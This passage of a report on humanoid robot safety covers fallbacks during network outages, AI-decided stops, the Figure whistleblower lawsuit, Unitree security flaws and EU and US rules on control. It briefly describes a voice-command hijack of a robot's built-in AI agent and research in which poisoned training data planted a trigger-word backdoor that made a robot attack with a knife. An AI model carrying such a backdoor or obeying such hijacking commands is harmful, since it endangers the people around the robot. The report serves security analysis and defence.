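| Hand over to a local model | The local model knows the task and its current state | It misjudges the task or drops the load |

A humanoid that freezes its legs in mid-stride falls, so only its arms can freeze. The designer still has to decide whether the arms should hold their position or a constant force. An arm that holds its position pushes harder when someone leans against it, while one that holds a constant force yields and may spill a full cup.

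Finishing the chunk is harmless if 0.2 s of it remains, but with the 1.6-second chunks in *CLIFT*, a robot walking at 1 m/s could travel 1.6 m after its last observation of the room. A chunk may also end at a bad moment, such as when a box is halfway over the edge of a table, because the model would normally send another chunk to continue the movement.

Sitting down uses less battery power and removes the risk of a later fall, but the robot has to detect what is on the floor first. Prather and Keller warn that a 60 kg machine can trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath if it slumps. A robot designed to sit during an outage therefore needs its own downward-facing sensors and an alternative action for when they detect an obstacle.

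Walking to a safe place demands the most of the onboard computer. It also keeps a 66 kg machine moving while no remote operator can see it. If a fire has knocked out the Wi-Fi, the robots may walk down the same corridors as the people leaving the building. A robot should probably not use this fallback while a fire alarm is sounding, and it needs a wired-in or audible way to detect the alarm.

A local model can keep the robot working, but switching to it can cause problems. The arm in Nishio's tests began the handover by opening its hand, which a humanoid holding a saucepan can't do. The local model needs a record of what the previous one had done, or it might pour a second cup of hot water into a full mug. Remote staff may also believe that the robot has stopped when it is still working.

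These reactions also work in sequence. A kitchen robot carrying a cup might slow down after 0.1 seconds without an answer and hold still after 0.5 seconds. After ten seconds, it could set the cup on the nearest surface that its own cameras show to be empty. After two minutes, it could sit down if the floor is clear. The times are examples, but the order puts the reversible steps first. Bivans likewise recommends slowing down, rerouting or pausing before a full emergency stop.

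### Stops decided by an AI model

A robot can also stop because an AI model classifies a situation as dangerous. Hansen and Xu report that Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 can halt a humanoid when a person comes near, and that the robot resumes work by itself once the area is clear. Their announcement doesn't give the number of trials behind this result, or how long the robot kept moving after the person appeared.

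Google's developer documentation makes it possible to estimate the delay. Google's *Robotics with streaming* confirms the limit of one video frame a second. For the model to reason about the scene, the developer's program has to add a text or audio prompt, which Google suggests sending once a second with the latest frame.

In the worst case, a person walks into view just after the camera has taken a frame, and the next frame follows one second later. Adding the model's sub-second latency, the order to stop could arrive almost two seconds after the person appeared, even with no network delay, and the robot would still have to brake. In the earlier example with a robot and a person walking towards each other, a two-second reaction would raise the separation distance from 1.6 to about 6.6 m. If the model missed the person in the first frame and noticed them in the second, the distance would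 be about 9.2 m.

The delay may be longer if the model's reasoning takes more than a second. In the Korean edition of Google's page, the sample program waits for the model to finish reasoning before it sends the next frame, to avoid interrupting it. If the reasoning took 2.5 s and a person appeared just after a frame was sent, the answer would come five seconds later, after 2.5 s until the next frame and another 2.5 s of reasoning.

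The sample program on the English page could also delay a stop command if a developer added one. Google tells developers to mark physical actions as "blocking", so the model waits for one to finish before it chooses the next. The program that receives the model's commands also carries them out one after another. Unless the developer changed that structure, a stop could wait behind a ten-second walk that it was meant to interrupt. The suggested prompt lets the model confirm that all is well, start the next step or finish the task, but gives it no option to stop because of a person. This sample code doesn't show how Google's own demonstration worked, but it isn't a safety system that developers could copy.

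A faster model would also have to be reliable. A safety function at performance level d should fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, and nobody has shown anything close to this for a general AI model. ER 2 was 91.3 per cent accurate at finding the moment of an event in a video, or wrong about one time in eleven, though this is a different task from detecting people. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the model misses fewer than one approaching person in 1,000, a maker would need about 3,000 test approaches without a miss. Even one miss in 1,000 would mean one every two days in a corridor where 500 people a day walk past the robot.

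A stop decided by ER 2 would also be missing during an outage, and Google itself rules out safety-critical use.

The model can still make a robot safer as an additional layer. A simple distance sensor can detect that something is 80 cm away, but not that a child is reaching for the kettle or that a person is standing on an unsteady ladder. Suppose the onboard sensor misses one dangerous approach in 10,000 and the model misses one in 20. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same approach once in 200,000. In practice they may fail together, such as in the dark if both rely on cameras.

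To get this benefit, the designer should let either the onboard sensor or the model stop the robot, but require both to indicate that the area is clear before it resumes. If the model alone could restart the robot, it would set the robot moving next to someone when it misclassified an occupied area as clear. The designer also mustn't slow down or remove the onboard sensor because the model is there, or the combination could be less safe than the sensor alone.

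### Designs in which the remote model proposes and the robot decides

The same division can apply to every movement. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando, who works at Panasonic's research centre in Singapore, suggests treating whatever a VLA sends as a proposal. A cloud model may suggest plans, a computer on site checks them, and the robot keeps final control over motion and stopping. Ando argues for this design but has not tested it on a robot.

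Each proposal would follow a fixed format that he calls an Action Proposal Contract. For a humanoid handing someone a cup, the proposal specifies the aim, the skill to use and the recipient. It lists conditions that must be met first, such as a clear path, and sets limits on speed and force. It also states how confident the model is, whether a human has to approve, when the proposal expires and what the robot should do if a check fails. An identification number lets investigators reconstruct the decision.

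The expiry time matters most on a bad network. Ando's example is 500 ms. In VLA-Perf's calculation for 4G and a distant data centre, an answer takes 273 ms, so it would arrive in time. An answer held up for 600 ms on busy Wi-Fi would expire before the robot could act on it. To measure the delay without synchronised clocks, the robot can put its own time stamp on the image and have the server send the stamp back with the answer.

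Checking the age only on arrival is not enough for a VLA. A one-second chunk of actions that arrives after 400 ms is still valid under the 500 ms rule, but the robot carries out the last of them 1.4 s after the camera took the picture. The robot would have to check the age of each action, or check every action against its own current sensor readings.

A *safety filter* does the latter. It changes the requested movement as little as possible to keep the robot within set limits. One common type, the control barrier function, limits how fast the robot may approach a boundary:

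highest approach speed = k × (distance to the person − smallest allowed distance)

With k = 1 per second and a smallest allowed distance of 0.5 m, the robot may approach a standing person at 1 m/s from 1.5 m away, but only at 0.2 m/s from 0.7 m. If a remote VLA commands 0.8 m/s at 0.7 m, the filter reduces it to 0.2 m/s. The calculation is simple enough to run onboard hundreds of times a second, and the same limit applies whether the command was late, mistaken or malicious.

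The formula is optimistic for a humanoid, because a biped may need another step to slow down without falling, while a wheeled robot can brake almost at once. A humanoid's filter therefore has to use speeds that the balance controller can actually reach. This kind of filter also checks only physical quantities, so it would let the VLA have the robot hand bleach to a child, provided the robot moved slowly and kept to a permitted distance. Judging what an action means requires a separate check, and the models best at that are often the large ones that run remotely.

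Ando's fallbacks include stopping, retreating, asking for clarification and handing over to a remote operator. The last is impossible when the link is lost, so the robot needs another fallback for that case. He also writes that the cloud should not have direct authority to stop the robot. This makes sense for how a biped stops, because only the robot can choose that safely. But the robot should accept a request to stop, unlike a request to move, even when it is badly formed or comes without a reason, and then find the safest way to carry it out.

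Bivans proposes a design that partly conflicts with this division. A robot requests permission from a site-wide controller before it enters an area, and the controller can refuse or slow the robot down if the area is crowded. The controller may have information about people the robot can't see yet, such as those around a corner. But safety then depends on the network again. The permission would have to expire within seconds, and the robot would have to stop at the boundary if it couldn't renew it. Otherwise the robot could walk into a crowd that arrived after it got permission.

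### The lawsuit over Figure's emergency stop

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says Figure fired him that September because he had warned executives about dangers. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post that quotes the complaint, reports allegations that employees stood close to the robots without reliable emergency-stop controls and that Figure dropped a certification of the emergency stop. Gruendel had recommended in writing that Figure keep a certified emergency stop, according to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary by the law firm DDG.

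The complaint also claims that the Figure 02 robot hit with more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain. It says a malfunctioning robot left a gash about 6 mm deep in a steel refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. If these claims are true, a slow or unreliable stop would have had serious consequences.

Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* also reports Figure's response. The company told the broadcaster CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods. It said it would discredit them in court.

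A manufacturer can drop a certification and still keep the stop button. Certification means someone has examined the whole chain, from the button through the electronics to the motors, and confirmed how reliably it works. An uncertified stop may work perfectly well, but people standing next to the robot have no independent evidence that it does. Certifying that chain also wouldn't show what happens after the motors lose power, which ISO has yet to settle for balancing robots.

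The account of what happened inside Figure is Gruendel's, and the company denies it. The written warnings and test data he describes could confirm or refute much of it if they come before the court. No ruling on the allegations appears to have been published.

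## Security audits: who else can take command

A robot that receives orders over a radio link can check only whether a message carries the right proof, such as a password or a digital key, not who sent it. Anyone who has that proof or finds a way round the check can command the robot. Any channel that lets a maker, an owner or a remote operator stop, update or steer a humanoid is therefore also a possible way in for other people.

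Disconnecting a robot from the internet leaves its local channels open. *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026) points out that the Unitree G1, for example, is also a Wi-Fi router. It broadcasts its own network, which a nearby device can join without internet access. Many robots also use Bluetooth for first set-up, most have a cable socket for maintenance, and some take spoken instructions. These channels work from arm's length to perhaps a few dozen metres, so an attacker in another country cannot use them, but a visitor, a neighbour or another robot in the same aisle could.

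Most public audits of humanoids concern robots from one maker, Unitree. Accounts of these audits often conflate three separate findings: that data leaves the robot, that an outsider can command it, and that the maker can command it. A robot may report its battery level to a server without being open to commands from strangers, and a stranger in the next room may be able to take over a robot that has never sent its maker any data.

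### What the G1 sends to outside servers

The main evidence about what data the robots send out comes from two papers by researchers at the security company Alias Robotics, who examined a G1 in September 2025. The shorter one, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), reports that two of the robot's programs connected to outside servers within five seconds of being switched on. The longer one, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), says the robot sent a status message every five minutes, or 288 a day, to servers in "China's network infrastructure". *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a review by the Czech robotics institute CIIRC, says the messages covered the battery, tilt sensor, motor positions, running programs and computer load.

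The longer paper calls the robot a mobile surveillance system, but the evidence for that is weaker. The team found that microphones and cameras constantly supply data to programs inside the robot, as they must in any robot that sees and hears, and that the robot has software for sending video to a cloud service. In the shorter paper, the researchers concede that their limited inspection did not confirm that sound or pictures left the robot.

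Status data can still be sensitive. Motor positions recorded over several months could show when a factory runs its shifts and roughly what the robot does there. CIIRC cautions that nobody has repeated the audit at scale on other versions of the robot's software.

According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), Unitree responded that its robots are offline by default and send basic data to servers in Singapore or the customer's region. Being offline by default is compatible with the audit, since a robot can report to a server only after someone has connected it. The two accounts seem to differ on where the servers are, but the difference may be smaller than it looks, because an internet address identifies a server's network more reliably than its country.

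One of the two programs handles software updates and also receives commands, so Unitree could use it to change how the robot behaves. The researchers did not report seeing Unitree steer a robot this way. Any maker that can install software remotely has the same power, since new software can change everything the robot does.

### A remote-control service that the maker left running

The clearest evidence that a maker could command its robots comes from Unitree's Go1, a four-legged robot that went on sale in 2021. In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published an analysis of a remote-access service that started whenever the robot was switched on. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the formal disclosure by a security group, says the service gave complete remote control to Unitree and anyone else with the right key. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue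 of security flaws.) Unitree didn't mention the service in its documentation or ask owners whether they wanted it.

The service worked over the internet, so an intruder did not need to be near the robot. CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1* reports that 1,919 robots had connected at some time, some of them on university networks. Field Effect's *Hidden ‘doggy door’ found in Chinese-made robot dogs* (2025) reports that only two were active when the researchers looked. An intruder could also have used a connected robot to reach other computers on its owner's network.

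AHA! calls the service a backdoor, meaning a hidden way in. Unitree rejects that word in a statement reproduced in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*. The company calls the problem a vulnerability and says hackers illegally obtained an outside provider's management key. It says the service was meant to let customers operate the robot remotely, and that anyone who logged in to the robot could see its files. Unitree adds that few Go1s were online and that its later models, including the G1, never used this service.

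Nobody outside Unitree can establish its intentions, which matter less to an owner than what the service allowed. The company has confirmed that someone with the key could steer the robot and watch its video. Its argument about visible files is weak, since few buyers search a robot's storage for programs that are not in the manual. Unitree chose the provider and shipped the robots with the service installed, though it says the leaked key had nothing to do with its own security management.

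Unitree changed the key on 24 March 2025, within days of the publication, and shut down the service on 29 March. Makris and Finisterre had sent the company a first, unconfirmed warning on Twitter in December 2023, almost 16 months earlier.

### Taking over a robot from nearby

The same two researchers then found flaws in the Bluetooth set-up of newer Unitree robots. They published their findings on 20 September 2025, after Unitree had stopped answering their messages in July. The flaws affected the G1 and H1 humanoids and the four-legged Go2 and B2. These robots share firmware (the software built into a device), according to *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD. Someone within Bluetooth range could gain full control of the robot's computer, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The magazine knew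 of no earlier major public attack method for a commercial humanoid.

Makris and Finisterre warned that a compromised robot could search for others in range and take them over. In their published demonstration, they only restarted a robot. They also pointed out that an intruder could block later updates, which would stop a remote fix from reaching robots that were already compromised. On 29 September Unitree said that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future".

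Later that year, Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of the Chinese security group DARKNAVY demonstrated a takeover that spread from one robot to another at GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that they took control of a Unitree humanoid by speaking to it, exploiting a flaw in its built-in AI agent. According to Villpress' *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*, that robot was online and the takeover took only minutes. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that the compromised robot then used short-range radio to take over a second one that was not connected to any network.

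This is the most direct evidence that keeping a robot offline doesn't isolate it. But the details come from press reports that partly repeat one another. Creative Collaboration's *Some humanoid robots can be hacked through voice commands, demonstration shows* (2025), for instance, relies on another website's version of a Yicai Global report. A stage demonstration with prepared robots is also weak evidence of how easily the takeover would spread in a warehouse.

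UniBLEed, which the researcher Olivier Laflamme published on 27 August 2026, is better documented. He described two ways to gain full control of the G1 EDU, the version for researchers and developers. One works over a cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi (CVE-2026-76639), and the other starts within Bluetooth range (CVE-2026-76640). Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, rates both flaws as high severity and lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected in *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) and its companion entry. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots with versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026).

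The computer Laflamme gained control of runs the motors, cameras and speakers. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes his list of what an intruder could do with it, which includes spying through the microphones and switching off collision detection on a robot that weighs about 40 kg. Laflamme also used one compromised G1 to compromise another, but only with two robots in the same room.

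If each compromised robot in a warehouse took ten minutes to take over another, and always had one in range, an attack that began with one robot would reach 100 in about 70 minutes. The ten-minute figure is hypothetical, and walls, distance and different software versions would slow the spread. Even so, a maker that needs weeks to send out an update can't stop an attack that spreads within hours.

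Reports about the fix differ mainly because it came in stages. In July 2026 Unitree added an ownership check to its cloud service. Without that check, any G1 had been vulnerable to any Unitree customer nearby. The faults in the robot itself remained, and according to Хакер, someone who had obtained a robot's key earlier could still use it. On 28 August, The Hacker News reported in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that it could not confirm any firmware that fixed them. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). It reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it himself.

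He praised Unitree's security team for its quick response, and the company paid him a reward. In 2025, by contrast, the company's silence led Makris and Finisterre to publish before a fix was ready.

| Audit | Data leaves the robot | An outsider can command it | The maker can command it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 remote access, March 2025 | Yes, including video | Yes, from anywhere, with the key | Yes, until the service closed |
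| G1 data audit, September 2025 | Yes, status data; sound and video unconfirmed | Not shown by the data findings | Possible through the update program; not observed |
| Bluetooth flaws, September 2025 | Only as a result of a takeover | Yes, from nearby | Not shown |
| GEEKCon, late 2025 | Not shown | Yes, by voice and from robot to robot | Not shown |
| UniBLEed, August 2026 | Only as a result of a takeover | Yes, from nearby | Not shown |

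### Defences and their cost in remote help

Most of the protections against a lost link don't work against an intruder. A watchdog reacts when messages stop, but an intruder's messages arrive on time and look valid. A safety filter limits what a malicious command can do only if the intruder can't reach the computer that runs the filter. Someone who has completely taken over a G1 could presumably switch off both the filter and the collision detection.

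*Signed commands* let a robot verify who sent them. The sender adds a code that only the holder of a secret key can calculate, and the robot checks it before acting. A running number, like the one in a wireless stop button's signal, lets the robot reject recordings of old commands. Updates need signatures even more than commands do, because an update can replace the program that checks them. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-45467 Detail*, the Go1 checked its updates only with a checksum, which anyone who alters a file can recalculate. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, all of Unitree's current models seemed likely to accept altered updates as genuine, although no way to insert one into the update process was publicly known.

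Someone has to issue, renew and withdraw the keys. A technician whose key expired on Friday can't help a robot that gets stuck on Sunday, and an offline robot can't receive notice that a stolen key is no longer valid. Using one key for the whole fleet makes support much easier, but a single leak then exposes every online robot, as happened with the Go1. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports a similar weakness in Shark's robot vacuum cleaners, where a researcher found that one machine's digital identity could be used to command others in the same region. Giving each robot its own key with narrow permissions limits the damage from a leak to that robot.

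A signature also proves only where something came from. At the IROS robotics conference in 2026, researchers showed that a small amount of manipulated training data could give a robot's AI model a hidden harmful behaviour triggered by a single word. In their test, the robot attacked a dummy hand with a knife (Koetsier, 2026, *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*). A maker that unknowingly trained a model on such data would sign that model like any other.

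If robots obey unsigned stop commands, any passer-by with a phone could halt a whole fleet, but if they require a signature, they may ignore someone who really needs them to stop. A reasonable compromise is to let an unsigned request trigger only a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, and to require a valid signature before a robot cuts its power. Signatures can't prevent an attacker from causing an outage by jamming the radio, so the fallback has to be safe even if someone triggers it on purpose, at the worst moment and many times in a row.

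For most organisations, CIIRC recommends *separate networks*. The robot gets its own section of the site's network, with a firewall that blocks all unapproved connections and keeps a log outside the robot. This deals well with unwanted status messages and attackers on the internet. However, the maker's engineers have to connect through a gateway the customer controls, which delays their help, and someone on site has to let each update through. Robots in the same section also need protection from one another, because a compromised one could otherwise attack the rest.

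A firewall can't block Bluetooth messages, because they never pass through it. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, advises owners of Unitree robots to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch Bluetooth off. He told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Most customers would find that hard to do. According to CIIRC, the G1 automatically restarted the reporting programs when researchers tried to disable them, and owners who modify the robot lose their warranty.

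Running the AI models on the robot or on a server at the site (*local inference*) means that camera images needn't go to a data centre and that an intruder at the model's provider can't steer the robot. It requires either a smaller model or a server that somebody has to maintain and patch. The robot's other programs can still report to the maker, and someone can still attack the model by speaking to the robot, as happened at GEEKCon.

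An owner could also keep the robot offline permanently. According to CIIRC, the Alias Robotics study describes this as the only sure way to prevent data leaks. But it rules out remote help and slows patching. A G1 EDU that has been offline since early 2026 still has its old firmware and will remain vulnerable to an attacker within Bluetooth range until someone updates it by hand. Unitree's cloud fix in July presumably protected such robots too, because the missing check was on the company's servers. SharkNinja, which makes the vacuum cleaners, likewise fixed its flaw centrally, so owners didn't have to install anything.

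A hardware stop outside the main computer is the one defence that still works after an intruder has taken that computer over, though it can't prevent spying. The maker shouldn't be able to update the stop over the same network as everything else, because an intruder might then disable it too. Fixing a fault in the stop would therefore require a visit from a technician.

For a company with a fleet and an IT department, the best compromise is probably a separate network, individual keys and a hardware stop, with remote access for the maker only when the site allows it. Agility's devices already work partly this way. A family can't be expected to run a firewall and a gateway for its household robot, so nearly all of its protection depends on what the maker has built in and switched on by default.

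### Real attacks and makers without audits

An audit can show that an attack is possible, but not how often attacks happen. GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of flaws, lists the exploitation of the 2025 Bluetooth flaw as "poc" (proof of concept), which means the attack has been demonstrated, and the entry records no actual attacks. This is weak reassurance, because an intruder with full control of a robot can delete its logs, and an owner whose humanoid drops a tray will probably suspect a bug. To find out whether an attack had occurred, investigators would need records stored outside the robot, which few owners are likely to keep.

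The audits also can't show whether other makers do better, because a maker with no published flaws may have robots that nobody has examined. Mayoral-Vilches explains that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. A humanoid that its maker only rents to a few warehouses is much harder for an outsider to take apart. Politics may also draw attention to Unitree, since the US communications regulator put the company on a national-security list in July 2026 (Humanoid Guide, *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*, 2026).

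Evidence from other machines suggests that the problem is widespread. Three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that the American company Ghost Robotics supplies to armed forces, let people on its local network steer it or lock out the real operator. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that INCIBE's advisory listed no fix for them. The same article describes a database that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group of security researchers, opened in December 2026. Of its 255 entries about robots, 167 concern flaws that an attacker could use over a network without logging in. Only 127 of the 255 (50 per cent) have a confirmed fix, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. These figures count only published flaws, so they have the same bias towards machines that researchers can buy.

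Some humanoid makers now invite outsiders to report flaws. AgiBot's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026), released a week after UniBLEed, covers its humanoids. UBTECH's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* commits the company to a first reply within five working days but offers no standing rewards programme. Such policies give researchers a contact, which might have spared Makris and Finisterre months of unanswered messages, but they do not show how secure the robots are. A buyer would learn more from an independent audit of the exact model and firmware being sold, repeated after major updates because each new version can fix old flaws and introduce new ones.

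## Who may halt or override the robot: contracts, law and regulators

Several people and organisations, unlike an intruder, have a right to command a robot, and they can disagree. For example, the owner of a kitchen humanoid may want it to finish the washing-up while its maker wants to halt every robot of that model. Contracts and laws settle some of these disagreements, mostly through rules that lawmakers wrote for other machines.

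### Stopping, steering, blocking a restart and disabling for good

*Stopping* a robot means ending its current movement, and *steering* it means choosing its next one. *Blocking a restart* means letting the robot come to rest and then keeping it from starting again, for example by locking its account. *Disabling it for good* means erasing its software or withdrawing the keys it needs, so that not even the owner can bring it back.

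A mistake does more harm with some of these powers than with others. A needless stop usually wastes a few minutes, though a humanoid may fall. A needless block can prevent a day's work or leave someone who relies on the robot without help. Whoever steers the robot can make it hit a person. It therefore makes sense to let many people stop a robot but very few steer it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires that when a machine has several control positions, using one locks out the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. A person at any control position can therefore stop the machine while someone else is steering it.

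### Who holds which power

| Party | Technical means | Usual legal basis | If the power is missing | If someone misuses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Stop button on the robot or a handset | Necessity, to prevent an injury | People have to wrestle with the robot | Pranksters halt it |
| Owner | Controls, power switch, account | Ownership | The robot obeys only its maker | It keeps working despite a known defect |
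| Site operator | Site-wide stop, network, zone controls | Control of the premises; duty to protect workers | Nobody on site can halt a contractor's robot | Cutting the Wi-Fi to stop one robot halts them all |
| Remote operator | Stop command, teleoperation | Contract with the owner or maker | A stuck robot waits for a visit | Spying or dangerous movements |
| Maker | Updates, account lock, fleet-wide command | Contract; product-safety duties | A defective fleet keeps working | Owners lose their robots over a repair or a payment |
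| Model provider | Withdrawing the model or its tool use | Terms of service | Harmful use continues | Robots lose their planner without warning |
| Emergency services | Stop button, call to the site or maker | Police and fire powers | Crews lose time finding out how to stop it | Robots halt where people need them |
| Government | Recall, sales ban, order to the maker | Statute | Dangerous models stay on sale | A state disables machines that people rely on |

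One company can appear in several rows. Agility, which rents out its humanoids, is presumably both their maker and their owner, and it also runs the program that gives them jobs. A government usually has no command channel of its own, so to halt robots remotely it would have to order a company to use the company's channel. Through such orders, a state can use any remote power that a maker builds into its robots.

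Bystanders have the weakest formal right to stop a robot, though they often have the best view of what it is doing. The European Union requires emergency stop controls that people can easily see, recognise and reach. A maker may leave them out if they would not reduce the risk, for instance because they would not shorten the stopping time. A humanoid maker would have a weak case for leaving them out on the grounds that a standing robot falls when its power is cut. The same passage lets an emergency stop trigger "safeguard movements", which could include kneeling.

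### What a contract adds

A customer's rights over a robot depend on whether they bought it, subscribed to it or rented it. 1X, for example, offered NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. The buyer of a connected machine owns the hardware but usually gets only a licence for the software and an account for the online services. The maker's power to suspend a robot typically comes from that licence and account.

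Missed payments are a likely reason for using that power. Some American lenders fit cars with a remote switch that keeps the engine from starting when the borrower falls behind. In 2014 The New York Times reported on borrowers who said the switch had shut off their cars while the cars were in use, in one case on a Las Vegas freeway. A lender can press for payment by blocking a restart, without shutting off a machine in use. Cutting power to a humanoid on a staircase over an unpaid bill would be just as unnecessary, and the robot could fall.

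1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that remote staff could connect to NEO and steer it only with the owner's approval, and that owners could put parts of the home off limits. He was describing the product, and a later update could change these limits unless the contract fixes them. The previous audits noted that Unitree's owners lose their warranty if they modify the robot. This makes removing a remote connection expensive, but it doesn't by itself give Unitree the right to stop anyone's robot.

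Most owners have no contract with the company whose AI model does the planning. If that company cuts off the maker, the owner can complain only to the seller. Buyers would therefore want their contract with the seller to list the grounds on which anyone may suspend the robot, the notice they must give and the functions that keep working. They would also want it to cover the end of service, which Moxie's owners had to sort out in a few weeks.

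European consumers have some protection even when they accept a supplier's terms without negotiating. A 1993 directive treats certain terms as potentially unfair. These include terms that let a supplier change a product without a valid reason, or end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice unless it has serious grounds. A defect that injures people would be a serious ground, but a new pricing plan would hardly be one. A company that rents fifty humanoids for a warehouse can't rely on this directive and has to negotiate its own protection.

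### European rules on lost links and remote supervisors

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, losing or regaining a network connection "shall not lead to hazardous situations". The machine must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once it has received a stop command. A humanoid would break these rules if it lost Wi-Fi and went limp while holding a 10 kg box, or if it regained Wi-Fi and started moving while someone was taking the box from its hands.

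The Regulation distinguishes two kinds of remote staff. A *supervisor* looks after a machine that can perform its essential safety functions without constant human involvement. Supervisors may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, so they may not tell a robot which of two boxes to take. They may act only while they can see the machine and its working area, and while its protective devices are working. Read literally, this condition would also forbid a supervisor whose video has failed from sending a stop command, so a maker who followed the wording exactly would build a worse robot. The drafters were probably thinking of remote starts.

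Under another sentence, which matters more for outages, the machine "shall not be able to operate" if the supervisory function is not active. Suppose a warehouse's humanoids run all their AI models onboard and their supervisor is in another city. If the site's internet fails, the robots could carry on for hours, but this rule seems to require them to stop. If the supervisor's console is in the warehouse and uses the local Wi-Fi, the internet failure does not interrupt supervision. The requirement applies only "where relevant", and the surveillance need not be constant, so makers can argue about how long a gap is acceptable.

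Someone who moves the robot's arms remotely, as in 1X's Expert sessions, would more likely count as a *driver*, a term that includes people who guide a machine by remote control. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, or if "no validation signal is detected within a specified time". The law therefore requires a watchdog timer, although the maker chooses the time limit. The rule suits a machine on wheels, but for a biped the only safe reading is that it stops walking and working while its legs keep it upright.

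The control system of an autonomous mobile machine must perform the safety functions "by itself", even when a remote supervisor gives the orders. This probably rules out a humanoid that relies on a supervisor or a model in a distant data centre to avoid hitting people.

After an accident, investigators need to find out who sent which command. The Regulation requires records of interventions and safety software versions to be kept for five years, and records of certain safety-related decisions for one year. But these records serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, and these provisions give an injured visitor no right to see them.

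Household robots may be exempt from all of these rules, because the Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A humanoid with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. It is much less clear whether a machine that folds laundry, opens the door and helps someone out of a chair is an appliance. If it is, the rules on lost connections would cover humanoids in warehouses but not those in homes.

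The EU changed its rules for AI in machines in the summer of 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, explains that the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply to machines directly. The European Commission has to write them into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's starting date stayed the same, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document on the amendment confirms.

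One of those requirements is that a human overseer can interrupt a high-risk AI system and stop it in a safe state. This would fill a gap for humanoids, because the machinery rules cover stopping the machine but barely address stopping the model that plans its work. Because of the delay, the machinery rules apply without this requirement for about a year and a half. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that in the meantime, only the provisions named in one paragraph of the AI Act cover machines.

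Updates fall mainly under a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers of connected products must fix security flaws free of charge throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Automatic security updates must be on by default where that suits the product, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out. A humanoid's owner could therefore refuse an update, which would avoid an unwanted change but leave a known flaw unfixed. A maker that goes out of business must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but the law doesn't require anyone else to take over the updates.

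In CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), several machinery industry groups asked to postpone the security rules in the Machinery Regulation. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, industry wanted to wait for the Cyber Resilience Act, partly because a technical standard was late. EUROGIP's account from August 2026 still gives January 2027 as the date when the whole Regulation applies.

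### The American ban on new foreign-made models

The most direct US federal measure on humanoids restricts who may sell them. On 28 July 2026 the communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it considers a threat to national security. Listed devices can't get the radio approval that most electronic products need before anyone may import or sell them.

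The category covers mobile robots, including humanoids and four-legged machines. According to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* (2026), a robot must be able to do things such as navigate or avoid obstacles to be included. The list names no robot maker. It applies to robots produced abroad, whatever the maker's nationality, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). Unitree's robots are covered because they are made abroad, and an American company's humanoid would be too if it were made abroad. The Department of War can exempt a device or a class of devices.

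The FCC acted on a decision by national security agencies, which it is legally bound to follow. The agencies' stated reasons include dependence on foreign suppliers and the risk that hostile actors could use the robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". The passages the FCC quotes describe what such machines make possible, but don't cite a case in which a foreign government has commandeered one. The audits of Unitree's robots show that the technical worry is reasonable, at least when the attacker is nearby.

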